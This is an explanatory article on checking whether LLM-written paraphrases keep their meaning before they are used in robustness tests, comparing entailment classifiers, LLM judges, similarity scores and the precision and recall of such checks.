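# Checking that LLM-generated paraphrases keep their meaning: entailment classifiers, LLM judges and their agreement

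## Why paraphrases must be checked before they test a model

A paraphrase robustness test measures how much a language model's answers depend on the way a question is worded. Researchers reword a question several times without changing its meaning, then put the original and every rewording to the model under study, called the target model. The target model's flip rate is the share of paraphrases on which its answer differs from its answer to the original wording. Another large language model (LLM), called the generator, now usually writes the rewordings. Each rewording it produces is a candidate, and a candidate is a valid paraphrase only if careful human readers, applying a stated standard of equivalence, would agree that it asks the same thing as the original.

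The answer to "How many US states border Mexico?" is four (California, Arizona, New Mexico and Texas). "What is the number of US states that share a border with Mexico?" is a valid paraphrase, so a model that answers "four" to the first and "five" to the second has the weakness that the test is meant to find. But the paraphrase generator might also produce "How many states lie along Mexico's northern border?", which drops the word "US". Six Mexican states lie along that border too, so "six" is a reasonable answer and perhaps the more natural one. A model that changes its answer from "four" to "six" has answered both questions correctly, but the test still records a flip. If this was one of five paraphrases and the model answered "four" to the rest, its flip rate would be 20% even though it made no mistake.

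A model's answers can also change by chance. Language models normally pick their words with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers on two tries. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*. With the randomness on, two answers from the model Qwen-3 8B to one wording of a question from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of factual questions, differed in correctness 6.6% of the time, compared with 17.2% for two different wordings. With the randomness off, repeated runs of one wording still differed in 0.2 to 4.9% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, compared with up to 16.4% for different wordings. So wording affects answers beyond chance. The team could conclude this only because they had first discarded the rewordings that LLM judges did not accept as equivalent. Otherwise, changes in the questions' meaning could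 have caused the gap between 6.6% and 17.2%.

### From hand-made changes to generated ones

The idea comes from metamorphic testing in software engineering. An engineer who cannot say what a program's correct output is can often still say how two of its outputs should relate, and test for that. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to language models with CheckList, a method and software tool for testing them. One of CheckList's test types, the invariance test, changes the input in a way that should not affect the correct label and checks that the prediction stays the same. For instance, replacing one city with another in a tweet to an airline should not change the predicted sentiment. Google's commercial sentiment service failed this test on 20.8% of the tweets and Amazon's on 14.8%. Because the test compares two predictions with each other, it needs no answer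 key and is easy to run on new text.

In tests of this sort, the person who wrote the rule guarantees that the change doesn't affect the answer. Someone decided in advance that city names have no bearing on sentiment, and the rule then applies to thousands of tweets. Free rewording has no such guarantee, and a single word can change the question. In an example from CheckList, "Is Mark Wright a photographer?" and "Is Mark Wright an accredited photographer?" have different answers for many photographers. Ribeiro and colleagues gave pairs like this to a model trained to recognise duplicate questions, which had beaten human accuracy on the standard benchmark for that task. It failed on 78% of them. That model is old and weak by current standards, but the dropped "US" is the same kind of error, and a machine comparing the two texts can miss it.

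In a recent example of this kind of test, Kostić and colleagues (2026) ran 23 models on reworded versions of three benchmarks: MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions across many school and university subjects; SQuAD, where the model answers from a passage of text; and AMEGA, which has open-ended questions about clinical cases. They made lexical and syntactic changes separately. For the lexical changes, Llama 3.3 70B replaced words with synonyms, under instructions to preserve the meaning and leave technical terms unchanged. For the syntactic changes, a parser analysed the structure of each sentence, and Llama then made one specified change to it, such as turning an active sentence into a passive one.

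Scores fell for nearly every model. On MMLU, synonyms lowered scores by 7.72 percentage points on average and syntactic changes by 1.64. The losses were 3.38 and 2.72 points on SQuAD, and 1.25 and 0.54 points on AMEGA, which is scored out of 50. Rankings barely changed on MMLU, where Kendall's τ (a rank correlation that is 1 when the old and new orders are identical) was 0.98 for synonyms and 0.99 for syntax. They changed more on the other two benchmarks, where τ ranged from 0.87 to 0.93. GPT-4.1-Nano dropped from 8th to 12th on SQuAD with synonyms, while GPT-OSS-120b rose from 14th to 9th with syntactic changes.

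Kostić and colleagues take the larger effect of synonyms as a sign that models rely on surface word patterns more than on grammar. This may well be right, but it assumes that the synonym versions kept the questions' meaning about as well as the rearranged sentences did. Swapping words probably offers more chances to change a question than moving a clause does. In an exam question on law or medicine, the nearest synonym of a technical term sometimes means something different. An instruction to leave technical vocabulary alone reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, so how much of the 7.72 points is due to the models depends on how many of the rewordings still asked the original question.

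### Why language models write the paraphrases, and why that is a problem

People could write the paraphrases instead, as they did for some years, but that costs far more. *ChatGPT to Replace Crowdsourcing of Paraphrases for Intent Classification* (2023) used ChatGPT to repeat an earlier data collection in which crowd workers had paraphrased short user requests. The crowd's 23,730 paraphrases had cost roughly $1,180, or about $0.05 each. ChatGPT produced about 36,000 for $3, around one six-hundredth of the price per paraphrase.

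For *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) wanted five paraphrases of each of nearly 53,000 questions from six benchmarks. They judged that writing them by hand was infeasible, so they used GPT-4o mini, which produced 264,761. These would have cost about $13,000 at the crowd workers' rate and about $22 at ChatGPT's rate.

Cheap paraphrases would be a pure gain if generators could be trusted to follow the instruction to preserve meaning. How well they follow it varies a great deal. *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026), a benchmark of computer-generated questions about scientific data, includes a hand audit of 50 paraphrases from each of three generators:

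| Generator | Same meaning as the original | Unambiguous | Fluent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 96% | 98% | 100% |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 78% | 80% | 94% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62% | 68% | 96% |

With only 50 pairs per generator, these percentages are rough, and the 62% could easily be 50% or 70% in a larger sample. But the difference between the first generator and the last is far too large to be due to chance. The last column is worrying because Gemma's paraphrases read almost as well as those from GPT-OSS, yet more than a third of them changed the question. Someone skimming for bad English would have noticed very little wrong. Model size is also not much help in choosing a generator, since Gemma was the largest of the three.

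The test results in Lunardi and colleagues' study give only thin support for the equivalence of its paraphrases. The researchers cite three patterns as support. The number of different answers a model gave to a question rose steadily as they added rewordings, reversing the order of the rewordings made no difference, and average accuracy was 0.54 on both the first rewording and the fifth. But the number of different answers cannot fall as wordings are added, whatever their quality, and equal accuracy on the first and fifth rewordings could mean that the two sets were equally good or equally flawed. The paper calls for further validation, including manual checks. Its main findings, that scores drop under rewording while rankings mostly stay the same, may be correct, but the size of the drop is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the 264,761 paraphrases were valid.

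In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) criticize many earlier studies for using paraphrases without rigorous checks, so that nobody could tell whether an inconsistency came from the model or from "meaning drift" in the rewordings.

### Two kinds of automatic check

Having people check every pair takes too long, as does writing the paraphrases by hand. At twenty seconds a pair, one person would need about 1,470 hours to read the paraphrases that GPT-4o mini wrote for Lunardi's team. Researchers therefore use other models to check the pairs and have people read only a sample.

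One way to check paraphrases is with a natural language inference (NLI) classifier, which decides whether one text entails another (if the first is true, the second must be), contradicts it, or does neither. It is usually a fairly small model that does only this task, so it can process a large batch quickly. Researchers run it from original to candidate and from candidate to original, and accept the candidate if each entails the other, a rule called bidirectional entailment. Both directions matter because a text that has lost a detail often still follows from the fuller version, but the fuller version doesn't follow from it. The section on entailment explains how the classifier's scores become a yes or no.

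The alternative is an LLM judge, a general-purpose language model prompted to judge whether two texts mean the same, either with a yes or no or on a scale. Its big advantage is that the prompt can specify what has to stay the same. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) used such a judge to decide whether a reader who had never seen the original would reach the same answer from the new version alone. By that standard, "half an hour" can replace "30 minutes", but "72 hours" cannot replace "8 days". About 20 rewordings per problem remained, across 1,500 problems from three benchmarks.

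An example from Thakur and colleagues shows why the judge needs checking too. The original problem gives the thickness of some books on a shelf and asks for the total. The reworded version splits it into a string of smaller questions, and the target model, Phi-4, replied that it had too little information. The test scored this as a failure. But the printed example is abridged, and the part shown contains none of the thicknesses. If the full version also left them out, Phi-4 was right and the judge should have rejected the rewording. Of the 32 types of change in the study, this one did the most damage, making models fail on 48.9% of the problems they had originally got right. When the team used different models as generator and judge, the ranking of target models by fragility barely changed. As they acknowledge, this shows that the models agree with each other, but they had not compared any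 of them with human readers.

### Counting a check's errors

A check can mistakenly accept an invalid paraphrase or reject a valid one. To illustrate both errors, suppose a generator has written eight candidate paraphrases of "How many US states border Mexico?" and an automatic check has accepted or rejected each one.

| Candidate | Valid? | Verdict of the check |
|---|---|---|
| What is the number of US states that share a border with Mexico? | yes | accept |
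| Mexico borders how many US states? | yes | accept |
| How many American states are next to Mexico? | yes | accept |
| If you counted the US states that touch Mexico, what total would you reach? | yes | reject |
| Give the count of states in the US that have Mexico as a neighbour. | yes | reject |
| How many states lie along Mexico's northern border? | no | accept |
| Which US states border Mexico? | no | reject |
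| How many countries border Mexico? | no | reject |

The check accepted four of the eight candidates, an acceptance rate of 50%. Its **precision**, the share of accepted candidates that are valid, was three of four, or 75%. Its **recall**, the share of valid candidates that it accepted, was three of five, or 60%. Its **false-acceptance rate**, the share of invalid candidates that it accepted, was one of three, or 33%.

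Precision matters most directly for a robustness test because the target model is tested only on the accepted candidates, and here a quarter of them change the question's meaning. Low recall is also harmful, but less obviously. The two valid candidates that this check rejected are the ones furthest from the original wording. A check that does this regularly leaves only near-copies, on which almost any model will look stable.

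Precision also depends on the generator, so a figure from one study may not apply to another. With a generator as good as the best in the *InfiniteScienceGym* audit, where 96% of candidates are valid, the invented check with 60% recall and a 33% false-acceptance rate would have a precision of about 98%. With one as good as the worst, where 62% are valid, its precision would fall to 75%.

Simple agreement with human readers has the same weakness, but worse. A check that accepted everything from the better generator would agree with careful readers on 96% of pairs despite a false-acceptance rate of 100%. Faghih and colleagues ran an LLM judge followed by an NLI classifier and report 92 to 98% agreement with human annotators on about 1,250 pairs. That is encouraging, but we can't judge how many invalid paraphrases the check accepts without knowing how many of those pairs were invalid.

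## Deciding what a paraphrase must preserve, and generating candidates

Precision and recall both depend on which candidates count as valid, so a tester has to decide what "the same question" means before judging any of them. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) defines paraphrases as texts that have the same meaning but may differ in words and structure. The thesis's own examples show that this definition leaves many cases open. "We met at the club" and "We met at the nightclub" are paraphrases only if the club was a nightclub. "My chihuahua is sick" and "My dog is sick" mean the same thing if the listener knows the animal, but swapping "chihuahua" for "dog" can change the meaning of other sentences, since a person who dislikes chihuahuas may like other dogs.

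### Four criteria, from strict to loose

A tester can choose among at least four criteria. Each pair in the table meets the criterion in its own row, and each pair after the first fails the stricter criterion in the row above.

| Criterion | A candidate passes if | Example pair |
|---|---|---|
| Same truth conditions | it would have the same answer as the original in every possible situation | "How many US states border Mexico?" / "Mexico borders how many US states?" |
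| Same correct answer | a reader who knows the facts would give the same answer | "How many US states border Mexico?" / "How many US states border the country whose capital is Mexico City?" |
| Same task label | it belongs in the same category for the task at hand | "The man got a discount." / "The man saved 10% with a coupon." |
| Same intent | the writer wants the same thing done | "How do I cancel my contract?" / "Get me out of this awful contract!" |

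The questions in the second pair have the same answer today, but their answers could differ if Mexico moved its capital. The rewording also requires knowledge of Mexico's capital, so a model may get it wrong only because it lacks that fact. Having the same answer is also not enough to make one question a paraphrase of another. The number of presidents' faces on Mount Rushmore is also four, but a question about that isn't a rewording of a question about Mexico.

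In the third pair, the coupon sentence adds a figure and a method of saving that the original doesn't mention. This matters if the task is to say how much the man saved, but not if it is only to say whether the news would please him. The fourth pair is an acceptable paraphrase for a customer-service system, which should start a cancellation in response to either message, but not for a sentiment classifier, which should label the first message neutral and the second negative.

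### Label-preserving paraphrases in ParaNLU

The discount and the coupon come from ParaNLU, a dataset that Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger published in 2024 to study what they call label-preserving paraphrases. It appears in *How Often Are Errors in Natural Language Reasoning Due to Paraphrastic Variability?* In the coupon problem, a man stands in front of a cashier at a grocery store, and the model has to say whether a new sentence makes it more or less likely that he is smiling. A paraphrase of that sentence must keep the correct label, not contradict the rest of the problem, and still fit the situation that the original described. The third condition rules out "The man has just won the lottery", which also makes a smile more likely and contradicts nothing in the problem.

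Three crowd workers each wrote three paraphrases for each of 1,000 problems. One researcher then read them all in context and accepted 7,782. The paper gives no rejection rate, but if every worker delivered all three, about 14% of 9,000 paraphrases were rejected. Another researcher and two outsiders judged a sample of 100, and agreement among the four readers was 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. So people can apply a fairly loose criterion consistently when it is written out and they can see the whole problem.

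Srikanth and colleagues also collected 7,295 paraphrases from two generators, one of them GPT-3, and validated them by hand in the same way. They measured consistency, the chance that a model gets two paraphrases of the same problem both right or both wrong. If a model answers a share θ of a problem's paraphrases correctly, its consistency on that problem is θ² + (1 − θ)². A model that gets four out of five right scores 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. Its overall consistency is the average over all problems. The most accurate model, a fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier, had a consistency of about 0.9 on the human-written paraphrases. On three of the four parts of the dataset, it was more consistent on the model-written paraphrases than on the human-written ones.

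The researchers attribute this gap to the human-written paraphrases differing more from the originals in vocabulary and sentence structure. If they are right, a test that uses only generated paraphrases makes models look more consistent than they are. But some of the gap could come from the criterion. If a paraphrase is allowed to add a coupon, the model receives new information, and its prediction may change because the content changed, not the wording. A stricter criterion would remove this doubt, but it would also exclude many of the most varied paraphrases.

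### Matching the criterion to the task

A paraphrase of a factual question must keep the same correct answer and preferably require no extra knowledge. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026), the study of synonyms and syntax described earlier, aimed for the strictest standard, which is that rewordings have the same truth conditions. A paraphrase of a maths problem must preserve everything that enters the calculation, although names and settings can change. For example, "Three boxes hold 12 eggs each" gives 36 eggs, but without "each" the natural reading gives 12.

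Opinion questions have no correct answer to compare, so the second criterion can't apply to them. Their paraphrases must keep the same truth conditions, but that may not be enough. "Do you support the estate tax?" and "Do you support the death tax?" concern the same tax, but opponents of the tax use the second phrase, and people may well react to it differently. A tester who wants to study loaded wording can include such pairs. In a plain robustness test they should count as invalid, because the wording gives a reason to answer differently.

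Tone also matters whenever the label depends on it. "He is thrifty" and "He is stingy" could describe the same behaviour, but one is praise and the other is criticism, so a pair can come close to passing the strictest criterion and still fail a looser one. An emotional opening to a factual question is harder to classify. *perturber* (Tran, 2026), a software tool with 68 ways to alter a prompt, includes additions such as "I'm really eager to know". These leave the correct answer unchanged, but the LLM judge in that study often classified an added persona or emotional frame as a change to the message. A tester can reasonably accept or reject such additions as paraphrases, as long as they decide before seeing the results.

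A question's meaning should include its presuppositions, which are what the asker takes for granted. "Why did the city close the bridge?" presupposes that the city closed it, unlike "Did the city close the bridge?" In one of Tran's printed examples, "What is the capital of France" becomes a question that begins "Why did the capital of France". The rest is cut off in print, but a question that opens this way normally presupposes an event and asks for its cause. The judge marked the pair as having the same meaning.

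A useful test for a paraphrased instruction is whether the same responses would satisfy both it and the original. "Summarise this in two sentences" and "Give me a short summary" express the same intent, but a three-sentence summary satisfies only the second. The required answer format is therefore part of the meaning, but models may not follow it even when the paraphrase preserves it. Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, tested five compact models on 150 queries of four types, with randomness switched off. When a prompt asked for a bare label or a single letter, paraphrases that kept its content could push the models into conversational prose. An exact-match scoring program then misjudges the reply, which may well contain the right answer.

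A candidate paraphrase that drops the line "answer with one letter" is invalid. If the line is still there and the model ignores it, the model has failed to follow an instruction but hasn't necessarily changed its answer. The simplest precaution is to reword only the question and leave the format instruction and answer options unchanged. It also helps to extract the answer from each reply before comparing answers, and to count format failures separately from changed answers.

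### Prompts and what generators do with them

Once the criterion is fixed, the prompt has to convey it to the generator. The simplest prompts only request several paraphrases. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) used one as a baseline, asking for up to five different paraphrases of a sentence without an instruction to keep the meaning. In their own framework, AUGMENT, they instead asked for one specified kind of change at a time: new prepositions, synonyms for adjectives and verbs, a switch between active and passive voice, a more formal style, or a change from standard American English to African American English.

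Each AUGMENT prompt describes the change, gives at least one worked example, limits other edits and tells the generator to return the sentence untouched if the change is impossible or unnecessary. It also forbids changes to words in brackets, so a tester can lock names, numbers and technical terms. Even a careful prompt can include a poor example. The one for formal style changes "love" to "enjoy" and "my lil guy" to "my companion", and neither replacement means quite the same as the original.

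The researchers ran these prompts on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, using short scenes from BBQ, a benchmark for stereotypes. Two people judged each candidate, and a third broke ties. To pass, a candidate had to follow the instruction, keep the meaning and sound natural. This is stricter than a robustness test requires, since an awkward paraphrase can still have the same meaning. The table therefore includes a column for candidates that failed because their meaning had changed, calculated from the paper's error percentages. The last column gives Cohen's kappa, which measures how far the first two annotators agreed beyond chance (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement). Each cell lists GPT-4o first and DeepSeek second.

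| Kind of change | Passed all three requirements | Failed because the meaning changed | Annotator agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal style | 92.1% / 88.7% | 1.8% / 4.1% | 0.79 / 0.75 |
| Prepositions | 82.2% / 65.0% | 2.0% / 2.4% | 0.76 / 0.92 |
| Synonyms | 76.7% / 62.3% | 9.5% / 20.0% | 0.23 / 0.16 |
| African American English | 71.9% / 75.8% | 0% / 0.8% | 0.45 / 0.59 |
| Active or passive voice | 33.4% / 38.5% | 20.8% / 10.6% | 0.51 / 0.33 |

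The results for changes of voice in the first column are poor mostly because many candidates did something other than change the voice. Between a tenth and a fifth of the candidates lost the original meaning, which is still a lot. The true shares could be somewhat higher, because the paper's error percentages add up to 100 for each kind of change, which suggests that a candidate with two faults was counted under only one of them.

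Synonyms did about as badly. One paraphrase changed friends "interested" in becoming a family's "new roommate" into friends "fascinated" by becoming its "novel lodger". The annotators often disagreed about synonyms, usually about whether a sentence sounded natural. They sometimes disagreed about meaning too. One accepted "avoided a lot of work" as a paraphrase of "missed a lot of work", and the other did not. Two of the three annotators were not native English speakers and none had formal expertise in African American English, so the figures for synonyms and dialect are less certain than those for formal style.

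Altered meanings may therefore explain part of the larger drop that Kostić and colleagues found with synonyms. But syntactic changes aren't necessarily safer. In AUGMENT, changing the voice of a sentence altered its meaning about as often as substituting synonyms did. The syntactic changes in Kostić and colleagues' study may have been more reliable because a parser guided them.

Chataigner and colleagues filtered their candidates automatically and then tested nine models on BBQ and eight subjects from MMLU. Averaged over all paraphrases, each model's accuracy changed by less than 4% of its original value. Some individual kinds of paraphrase had larger effects. Synonyms raised Falcon-7B-Instruct's accuracy on MMLU by 6%, and a change of voice lowered Gemma 3 12B's accuracy in abstract algebra by nearly 12%. The researchers conclude that averages hide a model's sensitivity to particular kinds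 of wording.

This is plausible, and it is a good reason to report each kind of change separately. But most of the large swings that they single out come from synonyms and changes of voice, the two kinds that most often altered the meaning. In one of the paper's own examples of a changed prediction, an econometrics question says that 3 of 100 fund managers "significantly" beat the market and asks whether this is evidence that the market is inefficient. The answer depends on statistical significance, since a few managers in a hundred would pass the usual test by luck. The synonym version replaces "significantly" with "notably", which removes the clue that the question is about statistical significance.

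### Why a similarity score is not enough

The automatic check that needs the least computation scores each pair for similarity and accepts the candidates above a cutoff. Chataigner and colleagues tried three such scores. ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts. BERTScore matches each word with the closest word in the other text, using a language model's numerical representation of each word in its context. Sentence-BERT represents each whole text as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares the two lists.

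For each score, the researchers tried a range of cutoffs and compared the accepted candidates with the human verdicts using F1, which is high only when precision and recall are both high. Moving the cutoff made little difference with ROUGE-L and BERTScore. Sentence-BERT showed a clear trade-off, and they chose 0.75 for all five kinds of change because it was the highest cutoff that didn't lower recall too much.

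No single cutoff could have classified two of their printed examples correctly, because the bad paraphrase scored higher than the good one. The bad one changed "interviewing an engineering candidate" to "discussing with an engineering hopeful". It scored above 0.75 and passed, although the annotators found that its meaning had changed. The good one, a formal version of a longer scene, replaced "completely bombed" with "was unsuccessful". The annotators accepted it, but it scored below 0.75 and failed.

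This happens because the scores depend on shared vocabulary and subject matter, which can stay the same when a question's answer changes. Wahle shows how little shared wording has to do with shared meaning. Removing "not" from "Do not postpone what you seek to do" reverses the advice but changes no other words. "Avoid procrastination" gives the same advice as the original sentence and has no words in common with it. Newer embeddings may handle such cases better than Sentence-BERT does, but a tester still can't use an overall similarity score to directly require that a paraphrase keep a number or a negation.

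AUGMENT's filter also had a rule for natural wording, which rejected any candidate more than 2.5 times as surprising to GPT-Neo, a small language model, as the original. The rule rejected a version that changed a "heated" argument to a "fiery" dispute, although the annotators had accepted it. For African American English, it did more harm than any other rule, perhaps because GPT-Neo is biased against the dialect. Such a rule favours ordinary wording, but robustness tests are partly meant to cover unusual wording. For formal style, none of the rules did better than accepting every candidate, since about nine in ten were already good.

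### Keeping out near-copies

A paraphrase can also be too close to the original. One that changes only a comma is valid but reveals almost nothing about the target model. Testers can remove such near-copies by limiting lexical overlap, the extent to which two texts use the same words. A common measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words the texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. Srikanth and colleagues showed crowd workers this score as they typed, to encourage them to move away from the original wording.

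"How many US states border Mexico?" has six distinct words. "What is the number of US states that share a border with Mexico?" has thirteen, and four of them are in both questions. The two questions contain fifteen distinct words between them, so the similarity is 4/15, or 0.27. The same calculation for two other candidates from the first section gives a less comfortable result:

| Candidate | Valid? | Jaccard similarity |
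|---|---|---|
| What is the number of US states that share a border with Mexico? | yes | 0.27 |
| How many states lie along Mexico's northern border? | no | 0.56 |
| Mexico borders how many US states? | yes | 0.71 |

An overlap limit of 0.6 would discard the last question, which is valid but close to the original, and keep the invalid one. This is acceptable if the tester uses the filter only to remove near-copies, but the overlap figure cannot show whether a paraphrase keeps the original meaning.

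Tran used a similar measure, edit distance, to check an LLM judge's results. Edit distance is the share of the text that has to change to turn one version into the other. Tran recorded it because a judge that reports "same meaning" for nearly every pair may be right only because the texts are nearly identical. Across 313 pairs, the rank correlation between edit distance and the judge's verdicts was −0.37, compared with 0.57 for embedding similarity. The first correlation is better read as a moderate tendency for the judge to accept a rewording less often the more it changed the text, although Tran describes it as near independence.

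Changing more of the wording tends to put the meaning at greater risk, but how much greater varies. In AUGMENT, DeepSeek changed twice as much of the sentence as GPT-4o when replacing prepositions, and fewer of its candidates passed. With synonyms, both generators changed 25.9% of the text on average, yet GPT-4o's pass rate was 14 percentage points higher. For African American English, DeepSeek made four times as many changes as GPT-4o and did slightly better. A more capable generator, or a prompt that suits it, can therefore give a tester more variety at the same risk of changing the meaning.

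Generating more candidates than the test needs also helps. DeepSeek wrote five synonym candidates for each sentence, and although only 62.3% of the candidates passed, 97.5% of the sentences had at least one that did. A tester could therefore keep nearly every question in the test, provided that the check can identify a good candidate, since one picked at random would be unsuitable almost four times in ten.

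## Checking with an entailment classifier

The cheaper of the two automatic checks uses a natural language inference (NLI) classifier. It takes two texts, called the premise and the hypothesis, and labels the pair "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral", where "neutral" means that the premise doesn't determine whether the hypothesis is true.

These classifiers learn from labelled pairs of sentences. A common training set is MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference), a crowd-sourced collection whose premises come from ten sources, including transcribed speech, according to the page for *roberta large mnli* in Microsoft's Azure model catalogue. Newer classifiers train on more datasets. *Revisiting NLI* (2025) used a version of DeBERTa trained on 885,242 pairs from 33 datasets. DeBERTa is a fairly small language model that is popular for this task.

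### From two texts to a verdict

Bidirectional entailment catches added details as well as lost ones. "She sold the car in May" entails "She sold the car", but not the other way round, because she could have sold it in June. Checking only whether the original entails the candidate paraphrase would therefore miss a candidate that drops the month, and checking only whether the candidate entails the original would miss one that adds it.

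The check has five steps:

1. The software joins the original (as premise) and the candidate (as hypothesis) into one input, with a separator between them.
2. The classifier produces three numbers called logits, one for each label. A higher logit means more support for that label.
3. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all three.
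4. The software swaps premise and hypothesis and repeats the first three steps.
5. It accepts the candidate if the probability of entailment reaches a chosen threshold in both directions.

The table applies these steps to the car sentences, with the longer one as the original. The logits are invented, and each cell lists entailment, neutral and contradiction in that order.

| | Original to candidate | Candidate to original |
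|---|---|---|
| Logits | 3.1, 1.2, −0.8 | 1.0, 1.6, −1.0 |
| e to the power of each logit | 22.20, 3.32, 0.45 | 2.72, 4.95, 0.37 |
| Sum | 25.97 | 8.04 |
| Probabilities | 0.85, 0.13, 0.02 | 0.34, 0.62, 0.05 |

With a threshold of 0.75, the candidate passes in the first direction (0.85) and fails in the second (0.34), so the check rejects it. The most probable label in the second direction is neutral, which is correct because "She sold the car" doesn't specify the month.

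### How the formula changes the verdict

Some code calculates the probability of entailment differently. The usage example on the model page for Facebook's *bart-large-mnli*, another MNLI classifier, drops the neutral logit and applies softmax to the other two. For the car sentences, this gives 22.20 / (22.20 + 0.45) = 0.98 in the first direction and 2.72 / (2.72 + 0.37) = 0.88 in the second. With the same classifier and sentences, the candidate now passes at 0.75.

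The page leaves out the neutral label because its example sorts texts by topic. The premise is "one day I will see the world", and the hypothesis is a sentence with a topic such as "travel" in it. The code needs a yes or no for each topic, so it compares entailment with contradiction. A paraphrase check needs the neutral label to detect lost or added details, because they usually don't contradict anything. Without it, the check can still catch "She didn't sell the car" but will let through many candidates that have only lost information. SHAP's *Multi-Input Text Explanation*, a tutorial for a software library that explains model predictions, keeps all three classes with a similar classifier, so a tester could copy either formula from a published example.

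Another source of error is the order of the labels, which differs between classifiers. In the *bart-large-mnli* example, entailment is the third number in the output. In the output of *nli-deberta-v3-large*, another public classifier, entailment is second and neutral is third. Code written for one and run on the other would read the probability of neutral as the probability of entailment. It would accept unrelated sentences, which are neutral in both directions, and reject good paraphrases.

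Researchers also combine the two directions in different ways. *BEACON* (2026), a method for detecting false statements by language models, requires a probability of at least 0.5 in both directions. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) takes the higher of the two scores, and explains that this is not meant as a strict test of equivalence. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) averages the two scores. The table applies such rules to the car sentences. The thresholds for the average and the higher score are illustrative.

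| Rule | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| At least 0.75 in both directions | 0.85 and 0.34 | reject |
| At least 0.5 in both directions | 0.85 and 0.34 | reject |
| Entailment is the most probable label in both directions | entailment and neutral | reject |
| Average of at least 0.5 | 0.60 | accept |
| Higher score of at least 0.75 | 0.85 | accept |
| At least 0.75 in both directions, neutral dropped | 0.98 and 0.88 | accept |

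The rule based on the most probable label is looser than a threshold of 0.5, because with three labels entailment can rank first with a probability just above a third. A reported threshold of 0.75 means little without knowing which classifier was used, whether the softmax included the neutral class, and how the two directions were combined.

### The rule in semantic entropy

Many recent uses of bidirectional entailment come from research on semantic entropy, a measure of how uncertain a language model is about the meaning of its answer. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, sampled several answers to a question, grouped those with the same meaning and calculated how widely the probability was spread over the groups. In their example, a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 if these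 count as three different answers, but 0.33 if the first two are grouped together, which better reflects how sure the model is.

To form the groups, the researchers compared each new answer with the first member of every existing group. They put the question before each answer and ran a DeBERTa classifier trained on MNLI in both directions. The new answer joined a group if entailment was the most probable label in both directions. This rule agreed with the researchers' hand labels on 92.7% of 300 samples from TriviaQA and about 95% of 300 from CoQA, two question-answering datasets. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words. At a much higher temperature, many answers were nonsense, and accuracy on 100 hand-labelled cases was only 61%.

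Comparing an answer with only one member of a group assumes that if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't always hold for their classifier, because it sometimes accepts pairs that are not quite equivalent. Small differences can add up in the same way when a generator paraphrases its own paraphrases, so a tester should compare every candidate with the original wording.

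In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues kept the bidirectional rule but mostly replaced DeBERTa with GPT-3.5. They gave it the question and two possible answers, and asked whether the first answer entailed, contradicted or was neutral to the second. They chose GPT-3.5 because it agreed well with human raters and helped detect wrong answers.

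One of their examples shows that the right verdict depends on the purpose. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, the model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The rule put these answers in separate groups because the year doesn't entail the day, so the model appeared uncertain when it had probably just varied the level of detail. The researchers count the separation as a likely mistake, but it would be correct under the strictest criterion for paraphrases.

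For short claims from biographies, Farquhar and colleagues went back to DeBERTa. Its recall was slightly lower than that of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they loosened the rule to count two answers as the same if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. "She sold the car" and "She sold the car in May" would pass. This is reasonable for answers, since a short answer and a more detailed one usually agree, but it is a poor rule for paraphrased questions, where dropping the word "US" can change the correct answer.

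More recent audits of the strict rule are fairly encouraging. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) grouped short answers with a larger DeBERTa classifier, had Claude 4.5 judge the groups and then reviewed its judgements by hand. It estimated the grouping's accuracy at 94%. Most errors separated answers that belonged together, often long-winded ways of saying "I don't know". *Anchor and Check* (2026) used a small classifier on answers to trivia and search questions and audited 200 pairs that the classifier had treated as equivalent. Of these, 8% were clearly wrong, so its precision was at most 92%.

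These figures don't carry over directly to paraphrase checks. An audit of accepted pairs can't show how many valid pairs the classifier rejected. Short answers to one question are also easy to compare, since many are nearly identical or plainly different.

### Questions

Most paraphrase tests compare questions, and a question is neither true nor false, so strictly speaking it can't entail anything. One way to extend entailment to questions is to say that one question entails another if every complete answer to the first also answers the second. "Which US states border Mexico?" then entails "How many US states border Mexico?", because anyone who can list the states can count them. The reverse doesn't hold, so the bidirectional rule would correctly reject the pair.

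But a classifier trained mainly on statements has had little chance to learn this definition. It will still produce three probabilities for a pair of questions, but they may mostly reflect shared words and topic. Faghih and colleagues combined an NLI classifier with LLM judges to check reworded questions, so the combined check's high agreement with annotators doesn't show how well the classifier alone works on questions.

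A tester can avoid the problem by turning the questions into statements. Ilia and Aziz (2024) used a similar step in *Variability Need Not Imply Error* to check whether a text supported an answer. They had a language model combine each question and answer into one statement before giving it to the classifier. For paraphrases, the tester could attach the known answer to both wordings. "How many US states border Mexico?" becomes "Four US states border Mexico", and "How many countries border Mexico?" becomes "Four countries border Mexico". Neither statement entails the other, so a good classifier should easily reject the pair.

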